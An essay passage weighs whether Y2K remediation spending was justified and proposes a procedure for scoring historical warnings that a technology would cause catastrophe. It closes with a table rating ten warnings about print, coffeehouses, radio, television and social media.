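The economist John Quiggin called the Y2K problem overblown before 2000, and in *The Y2K scare* (2005) he argues that most of the money spent on it was wasted. His best evidence is that places and organizations that did little had few if any serious failures. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, as did many small businesses and schools elsewhere. He thinks most organizations should have done advance work only on a few critical systems and repaired anything else that broke, a strategy called "fix on failure".

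Quiggin attributes the spending to the incentives of the people who approved it. A manager who advised waiting would get little credit for the savings but plenty of blame for a breakdown. Advising that everything be fixed carried almost no risk, because if nothing happened, the manager could credit the repairs. This makes it hard to trust claims of averted harm from the people who did the work.

But the unprepared countries had done more than Quiggin's account implies. Thomas cites estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. He also argues that late starters benefited from earlier work, because suppliers had already corrected software that everyone used and automated tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*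 also argues that people who prepared protected those who did not.

Quiggin replies that this is hard to reconcile with the original warning, which said that people had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia shouldn't have relied on other countries' work, if that was possible, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. That is a good question about Australia, but not every country could have waited for somebody else to write the corrections.

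Anderson's paper is especially useful because he dated it 11 December 1999, before anyone knew the outcome. He reported on a survey of systems across Cambridge University, which has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges that resemble small and medium-sized businesses. None of the bugs found by then would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January. He also found that some expensive scanners would have failed if their suppliers had not already delivered corrections. The survey therefore supports Quiggin's view that small organizations could wait, and Thomas's view that they could wait partly because suppliers had not waited.

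The Y2K claim is easier to check than most claims of averted harm, because engineers could set a clock forward and watch what an unrepaired system would do. But such a test doesn't show how long the repair would take, and fix on failure depends on both the repair time and someone noticing the failure. The hospitals' error came to light only when a health visitor saw that an unusual number of babies had Down's syndrome.

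The Y2K repairs probably averted many small failures and some serious ones. The forecasts that civilization would collapse and that poorly prepared countries would suffer badly were both wrong. Whether the benefits justified the cost is unknown, because governments did not seriously try to find out. *A precautionary tale* (2002) notes that people hardly discussed the question, and that the most common answer was that the money was worth it "just to be on the safe side". A quarter of a century after the event, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

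The record should also credit officials who were calm and turned out to be right. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

### The dataset that people have asked for

Some people who worry about AI have called for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would cause catastrophe. One proposal suggested paying researchers up to $20,000 to produce it in about two months. They would record whether people working on the technology shared the fear, and whether the argument could have survived scrutiny at the time. These details would help distinguish a physicist's warning about nuclear weapons from a columnist's warning about bicycles.

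Nobody seems to have built a fair sample of old fears. Pessimists Archive started from supposed false alarms, as did Hansen and Tickner. Mazur's cases come closest, but they concern health and end in 1971.

The proposed dataset would cover only predictions of catastrophe, so it would leave out most past fears about media, which were usually about something smaller. It could also never contain a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would survive to record it. Its supporters hoped it would help them answer skeptics, so they would need to set the rules for inclusion before looking at any outcomes.

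### A procedure for scoring warnings

A better count could follow these steps:

1. Choose the sources by date, for example every article about television in ten newspapers in 1950, and draw claims from them at random. Include hopes and reassurances as well as warnings.
2. Copy the original words, with the author and date. Never score a paraphrase from a later list.
3. Split each text into separate claims, and note for each the harm, its expected size, the deadline and any stated probability.
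4. Give each claim one outcome: borne out, partly borne out, failed, undecided, not yet due, or too vague to score. Demand equally strong evidence for success and for failure.
5. Estimate what would have happened without the technology, to judge whether it caused the harm. If people acted on the warning, also estimate what would have happened had they ignored it.
6. Record separately whether people now welcome the outcome, so that a change in values can't turn an accurate forecast into a failed one.
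7. Keep the coders from learning the warning's later reputation.

Some of this has been done before. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* asked its case-study writers when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators then did or failed to do.

The last step is the hardest, because anyone who reads a 1924 warning about radio already knows that Hitler later used it for propaganda. It would help to divide the work among three groups. One could read the warnings, with the authors' names removed, and record only what they predict. Another could study what the technology did without seeing the warnings, and a third could compare the results. This would stop coders from adjusting the meaning of a warning to fit the outcome, though it would not remove hindsight bias. If two people code each claim independently, how often they disagree will give a rough idea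 of how unreliable the labels are.

The sample would have to be fairly large. If the true share is 30 percent, a random sample of 100 perfectly coded warnings will usually give an estimate within 9 percentage points of it. Halving that error takes 400 warnings.

Warnings that state probabilities need different treatment, because an event given a 5 percent chance should usually not happen. In July 1998 Anderson told a university seminar that there was perhaps a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption from Y2K, a 15 percent chance of lesser but significant disruption, and a 60 percent chance of disruption through business failures abroad. He gave 20 percent to no measurable economic damage, which is roughly what happened. One such forecast can't show whether he was a good forecaster. With many forecasts, a scorer could check whether events given a 20 percent chance happened about a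 fifth of the time.

Most old warnings give no probability, but a coder can at least record whether the fear was reasonable at the time. In 1976, after a new flu strain infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey and one died, the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, and the epidemic never came. But according to Hansen and Tickner, every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, so it would be unfair to call the failed forecast a panic.

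The table applies the main steps to two warnings about each medium, based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Warning | Outcome | Did the technology cause it? | Likeliest mislabeling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Print: printed paper will last about two hundred years (Trithemius, 1492) | Failed | Does not apply | None |
| Print: printers are spreading errors against the faith (Leo X, 1515) | Partly borne out | Probably, in part | Panic, through value reversal |
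| Coffeehouses: they help the king's opponents (Charles II, 1670s) | Partly borne out | Plausibly, but nobody has measured how much | Panic, through value reversal |
| Coffeehouses: they are ruining university study (Wood, 1677) | Undecided | Unknown | Panic, because science flourished elsewhere |
| Radio: it risks uncontrolled political influence on the masses (Jarres, 1924) | Borne out | Yes, in part | Panic, by association with the Martian broadcast |
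| Radio: it can make the masses believe anything (Thompson, 1938) | Failed | Does not apply | Vindicated, because Nazi radio did real harm |
| Television: it contributes to many of the country's social ills (Johnson, 1968) | Too vague to score | Unknown | Either |
| Television: it draws Americans away from civic life (Putnam, 2000) | Partly borne out | Probably, in part | Panic, through normalized harm |
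| Social media: dictators will use the internet against their people (Morozov, 2011) | Borne out | Yes, as a tool | Vindicated for the wrong harm, polarization in democracies |
| Social media: Facebook could do in Myanmar what radio did in Rwanda (Madden, 2015) | Undecided | Probably contributed, but nobody has measured how much | Vindicated in full, before anyone has measured the effect |

Splitting texts into claims matters most for Thompson's column, which also contained a much sounder warning about a monopoly of radio. Any single label for the whole column would misdescribe part of it.

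Five of the ten warnings proved at least partly right, but that isn't a base rate, because the ten aren't a random sample. Most of them are famous or have attracted careful research. Nobody has studied the thousands of forgotten complaints about each medium with the same care, and those could easily have been right more or less often.
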